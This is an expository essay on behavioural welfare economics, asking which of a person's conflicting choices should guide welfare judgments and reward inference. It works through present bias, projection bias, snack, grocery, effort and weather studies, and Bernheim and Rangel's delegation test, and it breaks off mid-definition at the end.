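# Which of a Person's Conflicting Choices Should Count for Their Welfare, and What This Means for Learning Human Values

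## Why choices are taken as evidence of what is good for a person

Welfare economics studies whether a change, such as a new tax or pension rule, leaves people better or worse off. For more than half a century, most economists have judged this by what people choose. If a person would choose one outcome over another when she could have either, they count the chosen outcome as better for her. This works smoothly when her choices are consistent, but when they conflict, the welfare analyst (anyone who judges which outcome is better for a person, usually an economist advising a planner) has to decide which choices to count.

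Ferreira (2022), in *Which choices merit deference?*, illustrates the difficulty with a choice between an apple and a Snickers bar. Norah first has to choose a week ahead, and she orders the apple. When the week is up, she gets to choose again, this time for eating on the spot, and she takes the Snickers. Economists call it a choice reversal when someone chooses x over y on one occasion and y over x on another. Ferreira modelled the case on an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, so real people do behave this way. An analyst who wants to follow Norah's choices can't follow both, because they conflict.

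### Reading a ranking off choices

A person's *revealed preference* is the ranking of options that an observer infers from her choices among them. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, favour a minimal reading of the term, on which saying that someone reveals a preference for x over y means only that she chooses x when offered x and y. It need not involve any claim about her feelings or inner goals.

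Such a ranking is useful only if it carries over from one occasion to the next, which the *weak axiom of revealed preference* ensures. If a person picks x from a menu that also has y on it, the axiom rules out her picking y from any other menu that has x on it, unless she is just as willing to take x there. So if Norah takes an apple over a Snickers when those are the only two snacks, she can't then take the Snickers from a basket of ten snacks that includes an apple. This lets an analyst learn a ranking from choices between pairs and apply it to menus of any size, which Bernheim (2008) relies on in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*. By a classic theorem, if a person's choices from every finite menu satisfy the weak axiom, there is a complete and transitive ranking (one that compares every two options and never runs in a circle) such that she always takes a top-ranked option.

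No analyst can observe a person choosing from every menu, however, and Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff (2022), in *Supplement to Preferences*, point out that incomplete data require a stronger condition than the weak axiom. Suppose a person takes an apple over a pear, a pear over a plum, and a plum over an apple. These choices satisfy the weak axiom because no pair of fruits comes up twice, but no ranking fits them. (If she had also chosen from a bowl with all three fruits, any choice would have violated the axiom.) The *strong axiom* rules out such cycles. If a person takes x when y is available, and y when z is available, she may not then take z when x is available.

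Norah's two choices conflict directly, without forming a circle. Both times she chose between an apple and a Snickers, so unless she was indifferent, her second choice violates the weak axiom. A utility function gives each option a number so that the person always takes the option with the highest. No such function fits both of Norah's choices, because it would have to put the apple above the Snickers to match what she ordered and below it to match what she took on the day. Bernheim observes that no function of the options alone can account for a reversal.

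All this assumes that the two occasions count as the same choice. If the timing is made part of the options, Norah first chose between "an apple ordered a week ahead" and "a Snickers ordered a week ahead" and later between two different things, so the violation disappears. But Bernheim and Rangel show that her choices then no longer guide decisions made for her. If a planner is going to pick Norah's snack, the options are "an apple picked by the planner" and "a Snickers picked by the planner". She has never faced that pair, so neither of her earlier choices bears on it. If options are described so narrowly that each exists in only one choice situation, any behaviour is consistent, but none of it can guide a planner.

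Bernheim and Rangel therefore treat the time of choosing as an *ancillary condition*, which other economists call a *frame*. This is a feature of the choice situation that may affect what a person picks but that the analyst does not count as part of what she gets. Under this approach, an apple is the same option whenever Norah asks for it, so she has contradicted herself.

### The case for deferring to choice

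Ferreira finds three justifications in the economic literature for treating a person's choices as evidence of what is good for her. The first is that choices reveal preferences, and people want their preferences satisfied. The second is that choices are a good proxy for subjective well-being, which is roughly how well a person's life goes as she experiences it. The third is that a person's choices deserve respect because she has the right to run her own life.

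Evidence can most directly test the claim about well-being. Ferreira cites Waldfogel's study of Christmas and Hanukkah presents, in which people valued things they had bought for themselves 18% more per dollar than gifts from friends and family, sentimental value aside. Friends and family presumably know much more about a person's tastes than a planner does, so the gap is probably larger for planners. But the study compares people's own choices with choices outsiders make for them, so it doesn't help in comparing Norah with herself a week earlier.

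Bernheim gives several reasons, which he calls instrumental justifications, for treating choices as evidence of well-being. One is that no better proxy exists. Another appeals only to unambiguous choice: if a person consistently takes A over B, and nobody can get her to switch without misleading, confusing or coercing her, then she is very likely better off with A. He admits that this rests largely on introspection, since no one can check it against well-being directly. It also doesn't cover Norah, because a week's delay was enough to change her choice. A further argument, from John Stuart Mill and the liberal tradition, is that a society that respects people's choices will do better by them than one whose governors may overrule them. That is a reason to let Norah have whichever snack she asks for at the time, but a planner who must pick for her can't use it to decide which one to bring.

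The argument from self-determination doesn't depend on well-being. Bernheim traces it to libertarian philosophers such as Robert Nozick, who held that running one's own life is a right and not a means to something else. Nozick concluded, among other things, that taxation is morally illegitimate. Bernheim draws the milder conclusion that when governments do act, they should judge the effect on each person by what she would have chosen for herself. This doesn't determine which of Norah's choices should count, since she made both freely. The appeal to preference satisfaction doesn't either, because she revealed one preference when she ordered and the opposite one when she ate. Only the argument from well-being could in principle favor the apple over the Snickers or the reverse, and then only with some independent way of telling which choice better reflected her well-being.

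In a later paper, Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, reduces the standard position to three premises:

1. Each of us is the best judge of our own well-being.
2. Coherent, stable preferences govern our judgments.
3. Our preferences guide our choices, and when we choose we seek to benefit ourselves.

In his example, a policy will lead a diner called Norma (a different person from Norah) to eat a salad instead of a sandwich, and someone wants to know whether that makes her better off. People could argue about this indefinitely. Given these premises, the analyst can instead ask whether Norma would choose the salad over the sandwich, which is a question with a factual answer.

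The first premise gives Norma's judgment its authority, and Bernheim defends it on the grounds that it is her life and only she has direct access to how it feels. The second ensures that she has a single judgment, and the third lets the analyst infer it from her behaviour. A reversal like Norah's casts doubt on the last two. Either she has no single stable preference between the snacks, or she has one and failed to act on it on one of the two occasions. Much of the disagreement among welfare economists is about which of these is true. Bernheim drops the second premise and limits the first to judgments that don't rest on a misunderstanding.

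### What welfare is, and what is evidence of it

The three premises leave open whether choosing an outcome *makes* it better for a person or is only a sign that it is better. Some economists have written as if choosing it makes it better. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, quotes and rejects the claim that one policy is better than another for an individual if and only if she would choose it given the opportunity. He holds that satisfying preferences does not constitute well-being, even when the preferences are informed and rational.

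The simplest reasons for doubt come from Hausman and McPherson's *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009). People's preferences are not always self-interested. Someone may prefer to give most of her savings to a stranger even though it doesn't make her better off. People who do aim at their own good can hold false beliefs, and so prefer what is worse for them.

Choices can still be useful to an analyst. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes theories on which getting what one prefers constitutes welfare from accounts, such as Hausman and McPherson's, on which preferences are only evidence of it. Ferreira similarly distinguishes a theory of welfare from a proxy for welfare, which is something observable that an analyst can use in practice. One can consistently hold that a person's welfare lies in what she would want under ideal conditions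 and that her actual choices are the best data available.

Bernheim's 2008 paper instead defines welfare in terms of choice itself, partly because well-being is so hard to infer from behaviour. He describes a man who splits a cash prize evenly with a partner because taking it all would make him feel guilty. The man might be happiest if someone else forced the whole prize on him, since he would then have the money and a clear conscience. But no choice of his can reveal this, because if he chose to have the unfair split imposed, he would be responsible for it and would feel guilty again. By 2016 Bernheim had moved somewhat away from this definition and was describing choices as expressions of a person's judgment about what is best for her.

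Whether choices are evidence of what is good for a person or the standard for it affects what one can say about Norah. If they are evidence, it makes sense to ask which of her two conflicting decisions is the more reliable guide. If choice is itself the standard, there is no further fact about her welfare for either decision to get right, and the analyst may have to accept that neither snack is better for her.

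Bernheim argues against replacing choices with people's reports of how well off they are, because how people weigh the different sides of their experience depends on their purpose. Suppose a planner wants to select whatever most benefits a person called Norma. Norma is trying to do the same thing when she chooses for herself, but in a survey she is trying to answer a question, and her answer depends on how she interprets the words. For example, at a party she might say she'd be happier with wine but drink soda because she has to drive home. Her choice reflected something she cares about that her idea of "happier" left out.

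People who have had a colostomy report being about as happy as everyone else, yet many would pay large sums to reverse the operation. Bernheim suspects that they now rate their happiness relative to what has become normal for them. He still finds surveys useful for predicting what people would choose when their choices can't be observed. For example, the typical person never makes a choice that measurably changes the risk of an oil spill. Bernheim's argument is a fairly good reason to prefer choices to happiness scores. It is weaker against a survey that asks people which of their own choices they stand by, because that survey already asks about choices.

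### Present bias, with numbers

Economists have a standard formula for reversals that depend on delay. It describes *present bias*, which is extra weight on the current moment relative to all later ones. Laibson and, a little later, O'Donoghue and Rabin popularised it in the late 1990s. A person who chooses at a given moment ranks her options by

U = u(now) + β × [δ × u(one period later) + δ² × u(two periods later) + …]

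where u is the utility she gets in a period. The factor δ is ordinary discounting and shrinks utility a little more with every period of waiting. The factor β is the present-bias term. It shrinks everything later than now by the same proportion, however much later it comes. In Bernheim and Rangel's statement of the model both factors lie strictly between 0 and 1.

Suppose option A yields a utility of 10 in period 3, and option B yields 8 in period 2. Let β be 0.7, and set δ to 1 to keep the arithmetic easy.

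| Judged in | Option A | Option B | She picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 | A |
| Period 2 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 8 | B |

In period 1 both rewards lie in the future, so β reduces both by the same proportion and she prefers the larger one, A. In period 2 option B is immediate, so its 8 counts in full while A's 10 still counts as 7. She therefore gets A if she has to commit in period 1 and B if she can wait and decide in period 2. With these payoffs, any β below 0.8 produces this reversal.

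Ordinary discounting alone could not produce this reversal. With β equal to 1, the person compares 10δ² with 8δ in period 1, and 10δ with 8 in period 2. The second pair is the first divided by δ, so whichever option is ahead in period 1 stays ahead in period 2. Norah fits the pattern if we think of the apple as the option with later benefits and the Snickers as the one with immediate benefits.

The formula describes only what she picks and when. A may be better for her because 10 is more than 8, and β may be a distortion the analyst should remove, but the formula doesn't establish either claim. Bernheim objects to the name "present bias" because it assumes that the mistake lies in the choice made in the moment. He points out that one could equally say that happiness lies in living in the moment and that people over-intellectualise when they plan ahead. The same β and δ would fit that interpretation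 just as well.

Norah's conflicting choices also matter for reward inference, in which a computer program estimates from a person's behaviour the function that person is trying to maximise. The program will give one answer if it learns from the order she placed and another if it learns from the snack she ate. Bernheim and Rangel call the set of choices from which an analyst takes guidance the *welfare-relevant domain*. Whoever builds the program also has to choose such a domain, even if only by using whatever data are available.

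## How choices shift with delay, hunger and season

The experiment behind Norah's reversal, reported in *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998), took place in Amsterdam at banks, insurance companies, a hospital, a university and several shops. Read and van Leeuwen offered employees free snacks and asked each person which snack they would like in a week's time. A week later, they came back and let everyone choose again. Some people were hungry at the first visit and others had just eaten, and the same was true at the second visit, so one can examine the effects of delay and hunger separately.

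### Snacks at the office

Participants could have an apple, a banana, a Mars bar, a Snickers bar, crisps or *borrelnoten*, a Dutch nut snack. Eighteen other people from the same population had ranked these by healthiness and put the two fruits well ahead of the rest. Nobody mentioned health to the participants, and they didn't know they were in an experiment.

Read and van Leeuwen varied hunger by the time of day. They made the first visit either right after lunch, when most people are full, or late in the afternoon, when most are hungry. They said they would bring the snack at one of those two times the following week, which gave four groups of 50 people. On the second visit, they told people they could have any snack they wanted. Many felt they should stick to their original choice, so the experimenters said they had plenty of everything and denied knowing what anyone had chosen.

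The last column below follows from the other three, with some rounding.

| First visit, second visit | Chose fruit a week ahead | Switched from fruit | Switched to fruit | Chose fruit on the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, hungry | 22% | 82% of 11 people | 5% of 39 | about 8% |
| Full, hungry | 44% | 82% of 23 | 7% of 27 | about 12% |
| Hungry, full | 56% | 69% of 28 | 0% of 22 | about 17% |
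| Full, full | 74% | 62% of 37 | 8% of 13 | about 30% |

Of the 200 participants, 99 chose fruit when they had to wait a week for it, and about 17% chose it when they could eat it immediately. (Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, round these shares to 50% and 20%.) Roughly 70 of the 99 who had first chosen fruit switched to something else, while only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit.

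The people whose hunger was the same on both visits show the effect of delay by itself. Among those who were full both times, the share choosing fruit fell from 74% to about 30%. Among those who were hungry both times, it fell from 22% to about 8%, a smaller drop, but only 11 of them had initially chosen fruit. These people could have predicted what they would want by noticing what they wanted on the first visit, so Read and van Leeuwen don't think a failure to foresee hunger can explain their reversals. They compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. The smokers know how strong the craving is, but they ask their future selves for self-control that they won't exercise now.

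The present-bias formula can produce this pattern, but Norah would get either snack at the same moment, so β can favour one only if their effects are spread differently over time. Read and van Leeuwen give an example with β = 0.5 and no other discounting. One snack yields 25 units of utility when she eats it and 200 in the following period, while the other yields 100 in each. If she can eat at once, the first is worth 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 and the second 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150, so she takes the second. If she chooses one period ahead, β halves the utility from both periods, and the totals are 0.5 × 225 = 112.5 and 0.5 × 200 = 100, so she prefers the first. Following an earlier paper by Wertenbroch, Read and van Leeuwen call the first snack a virtue and the second a vice. These labels depend entirely on the alternative, so a stick of gum can be a virtue when compared with a cigarette.

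Hunger had a separate effect on the choices the four groups made a week ahead. People who were hungry when asked were about 20 percentage points less likely to choose fruit than people who had just had lunch, when both were choosing for the same time of day. People who expected their snack in the late afternoon were a little over 30 points less likely to choose fruit than those who expected it after lunch. So participants allowed for how hungry they would be, but they also let their present hunger influence a choice it had no bearing on. The two effects were additive, and Read and van Leeuwen found no reliable difference in their size.

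On the day, hungry people chose fruit about 10% of the time and full people about 24%. That 14-point gap is much smaller than the drop of more than 30 points between choices made a week ahead and choices made on the day. I would not use this comparison to rank delay and hunger in general, because so few people chose fruit on the day that hunger had little room to lower the number further.

Read and van Leeuwen used the time of day as a stand-in for hunger, but by late afternoon office workers may also be tired or bored. Each person chose only twice, so we can't tell from these data whether the same people would reverse themselves again the next week. Strack and Taubinsky prove that people with consistent preferences can produce even a lopsided pattern of switching like this one if they learn something relevant between the two choices.

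Hunger may also make people less willing to wait. The Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry* describes an experiment in which people came to the laboratory either after a ten-hour fast or within two hours of eating. They answered 35 questions, such as whether they would rather have five candy bars now or ten in four hours. Hungry people were less willing to wait for food, and about a quarter of the effect carried over to things other than food. Delay and hunger may therefore not be fully separate causes of shifting choices, because the same person may be more present-biased when hungry than after lunch.

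### Groceries on the doorstep

Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, examined whether people reverse their choices when shopping for their household, as well as when choosing a free snack. They studied 389 customers of two grocery stores in low-income neighbourhoods, 218 in Chicago and 171 in Los Angeles. The customers had signed up for what they thought was an ordinary promotion with free home delivery. Each filled a $10 basket from a list of 20 $1 foods, ten of them fruits or vegetables and ten sweets or salty snacks.

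A week later the delivery person arrived with the basket and, to the customer's surprise, some extra food. The customer could exchange up to four items. All the extra food had been on the original list, so anyone who made an exchange took a food she had passed over a week earlier.

At the first delivery, 38% of the Chicago customers and 39% of the Los Angeles customers exchanged something. Some of the Los Angeles customers also received a second surprise delivery, and across both deliveries 46% of all customers made at least one exchange. Sadoff and colleagues counted 203 baskets with exchanges. In 91 of these, the balance between produce and snacks stayed the same, as when someone swaps one fruit for another. In the other 112 the balance changed, and in 96 of those the customer ended up with less produce.

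The shift is in the same direction as in Amsterdam but much smaller. At the door, the average Chicago basket lost 0.2 of its 5.4 fruit and vegetable items and gained about 62 calories, or a little over 2%. These averages include the majority of customers, who exchanged nothing. The effect is probably smaller partly because the Amsterdam office workers had to choose again, whereas grocery customers who did nothing kept what they had ordered. A basket of groceries is also less of an immediate temptation than a Snickers bar, although the Los Angeles customers said they ate most of the food within three days.

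Sadoff and colleagues ran the Los Angeles study partly to answer objections to the Chicago one. In Chicago all the fruit and vegetables were perishable and none of the snacks were, so customers might have been getting rid of bruised produce. In Los Angeles most items of both kinds were perishable, and some of the vegetables came in factory packaging while most of the snacks came fresh from the bakery. Customers there could also choose from all 20 foods, rather than only from four extra foods the researchers had picked, as in Chicago. The results hardly changed, so bruised produce is an unlikely explanation, and the study also serves as a full-scale replication.

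A customer's behavior at one delivery was a limited guide to their behavior at the next. Of the 85 Los Angeles customers who received a second surprise delivery, 34 had exchanged something the first time, and 28 of those did so again. Of the 51 who had kept their first basket as it was, 29 exchanged something the second time. An analyst who had labeled these customers consistent or inconsistent after the first delivery would have been wrong about more than half of the "consistent" group a week later. Sadoff and colleagues looked for predictors of who changed and found nothing clear.

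The researchers could see what people chose, but not what they ate or who in the household ate it. They also asked customers whether they wanted to give up the option to exchange, and about half did, though people who had exchanged before were less likely to.

### Work and money

In both food studies, the second choice surprised participants, and the experimenters had little control over what happened to them between choices. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) ran a more controlled test in *Working Over Time*, using unpleasant work instead of food. They recruited 102 participants through a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, for a seven-week study. Participants transcribed blurry strings of Greek letters and completed rows in Tetris, and each task took a little under a minute.

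In the first week, participants divided tasks between the second and third weeks. They divided them again in the second week, when that week's share was due the same day. Each time, they chose at five exchange rates, with each task done in the second week replacing between half a task and one and a half tasks in the third. Participants knew from the start that they would choose twice and that exactly one of these decisions would count. Everyone who finished received $100 in the seventh week, however they had divided the work.

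When people chose a week ahead, they gave themselves about 9% more work for the earlier date than when they chose on that date. The design rules out several other explanations. Participants couldn't trade the tasks with anyone in the study, and they always took part on the same day of the week. They had to do ten tasks of each type every week before making any decision, so they always chose with a fresh sense of how tedious the work was. Augenblick and colleagues included this requirement to prevent people from planning while rested and revising while tired.

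The experimenters didn't control what else was happening in participants' lives. A participant who put off work because she unexpectedly had an exam to study for would look the same as one who put it off because she felt like it. People who sign up for seven weeks of tedious tasks with most of the pay at the end may also be more patient than average.

When the same participants divided sums of money between dates, Augenblick and colleagues found almost no present bias. Earlier experiments had often found it. In one they cite, about 47% of people chose inconsistently between hypothetical payments, and about 60% of those were biased towards the present. But people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it. Someone who can borrow and save should take whichever payment is worth more at the going interest rate and spend when she likes, so her choice may not reveal how impatient she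 is. She may also prefer cash today because she doubts that the experimenter will pay her next month. When researchers took care to make later payments as reliable and convenient as immediate ones, the present bias in monetary choices mostly disappeared. Experiments with money are therefore weak evidence about whether people's choices about their own consumption conflict.

Many later studies have also had people choose in advance and then choose again. Strack and Taubinsky list 15, nine of them about work and the rest about entertainment, financial plans, opioid use and food. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing either two days ahead or when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect. In the Berkeley study any given decision might not have counted, so its 9% figure may be too low. However,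 Reddinger's result comes from one experiment by one researcher, and the paper was still a job-market paper in September 2025.

In an effort experiment that Gibson co-authored, researchers gave people information about their own past choices. The participants' responses ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency and fitted the idea that people are too optimistic when they plan. Someone who takes on too much work for next Tuesday because she expects to get through it quickly has made a factual mistake, so it would be wrong to describe her with a β below 1.

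A well-known result from the same field has failed to replicate. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, repeated a 2002 experiment on whether deadlines help people who procrastinate. Changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on all three measures of performance, and evenly spaced, externally imposed deadlines worked no better than the alternatives. This is evidence against imposing deadlines, a popular remedy for procrastination. It has less bearing on whether people change their minds as work approaches, which the experiment did not directly test.

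### Projection bias

Present bias can't explain why hungry office workers ordered more chocolate for the following week. They had to wait a week for their snack just like everyone else, so β applied equally to all of them. Economists attribute this effect to *projection bias*, which means predicting one's future tastes as if they were closer to one's current tastes than they will be. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, gave it a simple formula:

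predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the current state

A "state" is anything that affects a person's tastes, such as hunger, the weather or an addiction. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the bias. If α is 0, she predicts her future tastes correctly, and if α is 1, she assumes they will stay as they are now. In between, she expects her tastes to change in the right direction but by too little.

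Suppose that a snack is worth 10 to a person when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, that an apple is worth 5 to her either way, and that α is 0.4. She goes shopping hungry for something to eat later, when she will be full. She predicts that the snack will then be worth

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2

to her. This is slightly more than the 5 she expects from the apple, so she buys the snack. When the time comes she gets 2 from it and would have got 5 from the apple.

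If she shops when full for a time when she will be hungry, she values the snack at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. This is below the 10 it will be worth, but still above the apple's value, so she makes the right choice. Projection bias always distorts her prediction here, but it changes what she buys only if it reverses her ranking of the options. With these payoffs, the hungry shopper errs if α is above 0.375, and the full shopper errs only if it is above 0.625.

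Loewenstein and colleagues apply this idea to the Amsterdam data. They treat the week-ahead choices of people whose hunger would be the same at both visits as showing true preferences. On that assumption, 78% of people want an unhealthy snack for when they are hungry and 26% for when they are full. People who were hungry but expected to be full should then have chosen unhealthy snacks 26% of the time, but 44% did. (Loewenstein and colleagues give 42%, but Read and van Leeuwen's table of switches has 22 people out of 50.) People who were full but expected to be hungry should have chosen them 78% of the time, but only 56% did. Both groups adjusted in the right direction, but the first fell about a third short of the full adjustment and the second about two fifths. These figures are shares of people, not utilities, so they don't give an estimate of α, but they suggest that the 0.4 in the example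 isn't far-fetched.

One can question the assumption about true preferences. Of the people who were full both times, 26% chose an unhealthy snack a week ahead, but about 70% took one when they could eat it at once. If the choice on the day reflects what a person really wants, the week-ahead choices that Loewenstein and colleagues use as their benchmark were themselves very inaccurate.

Economists usually treat the choice made on the spot as the mistake when they diagnose present bias, and the choice made in advance when they diagnose projection bias. Krügel and Uhl (2023) argue in *The behavioral economics of dynamically inconsistent behavior* that the two biases are very hard to tell apart in practice, so an economist who wants to overrule one of a person's choices can pick whichever diagnosis makes that choice the mistake. An employee who orders an apple after lunch and grabs a Snickers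 the following week when she is hungry may have failed to imagine her hunger, or she may have given in to temptation. She may also have known exactly how hungry she would be and ordered the apple to stop herself from having the Snickers.

The Amsterdam data help somewhat with this question at the level of groups. If projection bias were the only influence, people who were hungry at first and full later should have moved towards fruit on the second visit, because their hunger had passed. Instead, the share choosing fruit fell from 56% to about 17%, so some other influence far outweighed projection bias. But this doesn't help with the individual employee, whose two choices fit either account.

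Krügel and Uhl describe a similar experiment by Sayette and colleagues. Smokers said how much money they would need to delay a cigarette by five minutes at a later session, which they would attend after at least 12 hours without smoking. Some had just gone 12 hours without smoking when they answered, while others had been smoking as usual. At the later session, when everyone was craving a cigarette, they could name a new amount. Those who had first answered without a craving changed their amounts more. Since both groups faced the same delay and ended in the same state, the difference between them must come from the state in which they made their first choice.

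Projection bias also seems to affect predictions about much larger changes. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which people waiting for a kidney transplant predicted how good their lives would be a year later with and without one. Those who got a transplant later rated their lives lower than they had predicted, and those who didn't get one rated theirs higher. Both groups had underestimated how much they would get used to their circumstances. The study used ratings rather than choices, so it shares the weaknesses of happiness surveys, which the experiments with hunger and craving avoid.

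### Weather and season

A person's tastes also vary over the year, and economists can study this with sales records instead of experiments. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) estimate that if the temperature is 30°F (about 17°C) lower on the day a customer orders a cold-weather item, the probability that the customer returns it rises by 3.95 percent. This would make sense if the cold leads customers to overestimate how much they will want the item on an average day. If people who order on cold days simply needed the item more, we would expect them to return it less often. Returns are useful evidence because they show a second decision by the same customer about the same item. But people also return coats that don't fit, and those who order on cold days may differ from those who order on mild ones.

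In *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, the largest study of this kind, Busse and colleagues examined more than forty million vehicle sales and four million house sales. They found that the weather at the time of purchase strongly affects whether people buy a convertible, a four-wheel drive or a black car. NBER's digest of the study (2012) reports that buyers are more likely to choose a convertible when it is warm or sunny and a four-wheel drive after a snowstorm. Buyers also pay more for houses with a swimming pool or central air conditioning in summer than in winter. People normally own a house or car through many seasons, so the weather in the week of purchase should matter very little.

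Busse and colleagues found evidence that sunny weather increases convertible sales not just by making test drives easier. Cloud cover affects sales even though people can test-drive a convertible under clouds, and the weather also influences people who have owned a convertible before and hardly need a test drive. Buyers are also more likely to trade a car in quickly if they bought it on a day with unusually good weather. Still, most of these buyers appear in the data only once, so the researchers infer what a July buyer would have done in January from what other people did in January. Read and van Leeuwen, by contrast, saw the same person choose twice.

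Loewenstein and colleagues explain why such mistakes can lead people to buy too much. Using the snack's numbers, suppose a convertible is worth 10 to a buyer on a sunny day and 2 on a cloudy one, half of all days are sunny, and the car costs the equivalent of 7 a day. On average it is worth 6, so she shouldn't buy it. With α at 0.4, however, on a sunny day she values future sunny days correctly at 10 but future cloudy ones at 5.2, which averages 7.6, so she buys. On a cloudy day her average is only 4.4. If she could visit the dealer just once, she would be as likely to undervalue the car as to overvalue it. But she can decline on any number of cloudy days and still buy on the first sunny one, and reselling a car is harder than buying it.

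Cinema tickets provide a cleaner test than cars, because a ticket is for a single evening. Buchheim and Kolaska (2017) studied online advance sales for an outdoor cinema and found, in Krügel and Uhl's summary, that sunshine at the time of sale increased sales even though it didn't predict the weather on the night of the film. Buyers may have projected their mood in the sunshine onto the evening of the show, wrongly expected the good weather to last, or simply been reminded of the outdoor cinema by the sunshine. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that their formula would work in much the same way if people misjudged changes in their circumstances rather than in their tastes, so ticket sales alone can't distinguish a mistake about the weather from a mistake about what one will enjoy.

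## When a changed choice is a real conflict

Many apparent reversals of choice disappear once the analyst describes the options fully. Someone who eats a sandwich at noon and turns one down at one o'clock may want the same thing throughout, which is to eat when she is hungry and not when she has just eaten. She could have stated that preference before making either choice.

### What a person gets in each state

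A *state-contingent option* specifies what a person gets in each state she might be in. If the states are hungry and full, there are four such options for a sandwich: getting one in both states, only when hungry, only when full, or never. Most people would rank "only when hungry" first at any time of day. Their choices change between noon and one o'clock because their state changes, but their ranking of the four options stays the same.

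Bernheim and Rangel allow for this. In their theory, an option can be a plan that makes consumption depend on chance events, and they give hunger as an example of a state that matters for welfare. The planner doesn't need to observe the state, which may be private, like a passing mood. Without observing it, he can still give the sandwich eater what she ranks first by leaving a sandwich within reach and letting her decide.

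Describing the options more fully doesn't remove every reversal related to weather or hunger. Whatever happens later, a convertible bought on a sunny day gives its owner almost the same thing as one bought on a cloudy day, so if she would buy it on the sunny day and refuse it on the cloudy one, her choices conflict.

### The delegation test

An analyst could make any reversal disappear by adding enough detail to the options, so he needs a rule for which details to add. Bernheim and Rangel propose asking which details would stay the same if a planner chose for the person. Suppose the planner has to give someone either a red car or a green one. Red looks the same to her whoever picked it, so colour belongs to the option, and the planner can sensibly ask which car she would choose. The time of choosing fails this test, as Norah's snacks showed, so it is a frame.

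The time of choosing affected Norah because she was the one choosing, and it has no such effect on her when a planner decides. Suppose we still included the time in the description of her options but left out who chooses, so that they became "an apple chosen a week ahead" and "a Snickers chosen on the day". A planner who followed her choices would then give her the apple if he happened to decide a week early and the Snickers if he decided at the last minute. Bernheim and Rangel note that nobody working on time inconsistency has adopted this standard.

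Some facts about timing pass the test. A patient may care whether she hears a test result today or next month, because she will worry until she hears. The wait is just as long if her doctor decides when to tell her, so the wait is part of the option. Economists who study anxiety and hope treat the date when uncertainty ends as part of what a person gets.

Analysts may apply the test differently. Few people would object to calling an arbitrary number a frame when someone has just seen it and it sways her answer, but other cases are less clear. Bernheim suggests two further kinds of evidence. One is that a condition demonstrably confuses people about the decision they face, which makes it a frame. The other is what people say they care about. Bernheim thinks asking them this avoids the main problems of happiness surveys, because the analyst only needs to know whether people care about something,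 not how much.

### Norman's two kinds of hunger

Bernheim and Rangel (2008) and Bernheim (2016) seem to contradict each other about hunger. The 2008 paper treats hunger as a state that matters for welfare and explicitly contrasts it with frames. In Bernheim's 2016 example, Norman has to order lunch a week before a meeting. His choice between a sandwich and a salad may depend on whether he orders at 1 pm, when he has just eaten, or at 4 pm, when he is hungry. Bernheim treats the time at which Norman orders, and with it his hunger at that time, as a frame.

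The 2008 paper is about how hungry a person is when she eats, while the lunch example is about how hungry Norman is when he orders, a week before the meeting. Hunger at the meal affects what the meal does for the person eating it, whoever orders it. A planner ordering for Norman can ignore how hungry he is at the time of ordering, because the meal is a week away. So under the delegation test, hunger at the meal is part of the option, and hunger at the time of ordering is part of the frame.

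The Amsterdam office workers' choices depended both on how hungry they were when ordering and on how hungry they would be when eating. Only the effect of hunger at the time of ordering is evidence of conflict, since an employee who wants crisps for a hungry afternoon and an apple for after lunch has consistent preferences that depend on how hungry he will be. To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs choices made in advance. When Norman picks his lunch at the table, he is as hungry choosing it as he is eating it, so we can't tell from his choice whether hunger changed what he would enjoy or only how he decided.

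Bernheim admits that Norman's behaviour can be interpreted differently, because Norman may care about what he orders and when, as well as what he eats. On that view each of his options combines an order with a meal, no frame is involved, and he hasn't contradicted himself. But then somebody ordering for him can't use his own orders as a guide. Bernheim therefore recommends assuming that people care about the conditions of choosing only insofar as these affect what they end up with. He calls this the least problematic route to a usable theory, which is a reason to make the assumption but not evidence that it is true.

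### Changing one's mind for good reasons

Even when two choices are between the same things, the person may know more on the later occasion. Strack and Taubinsky show how much this can explain. Suppose that on 80% of days a person prefers an unhealthy snack to a healthy one by 1 unit of utility. On the other 20% she feels so full of rich food that she prefers the healthy snack by 5 units. If she has to order before she knows which kind of day it will be, the healthy snack is ahead by

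0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2

so she orders it. Then, if she may choose again on the day, she switches to the unhealthy snack 80% of the time. An observer would see someone who plans to eat well and usually gives in, but she has no present bias and has made no mistake.

Her welfare depends on whether the analyst recognises this. If he takes her for someone with a self-control problem and holds her to her order, she is only 0.2 units better off on average than if she always ate the unhealthy snack. If he lets her decide on the day, she is 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit better off on average than if she always ate it. Holding her to her order therefore leaves her 0.8 units worse off on average than letting her decide.

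Strack and Taubinsky also reproduce the Amsterdam totals with people of this kind. Suppose that 62% of them already know when they order how they will feel, and 38% don't. All of the uncertain group order the healthy snack, as do a fifth of the others, which makes about 50%. On the day, 20% choose it. About 30% of people switch from healthy to unhealthy and nobody switches the other way. (Strack and Taubinsky give 38% for the switchers, but a fifth of the uncertain group still want the healthy snack when the day comes.)

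Their general result uses a precise definition of consistency. Let f(s) be the probability of state s, and u(x, s) the utility of option x in that state. A state here is anything she learns between the two choices that affects how much she wants each option. A time-consistent person prefers x to y

- on the day, if u(x, s) is greater than u(y, s) in the state that has come about
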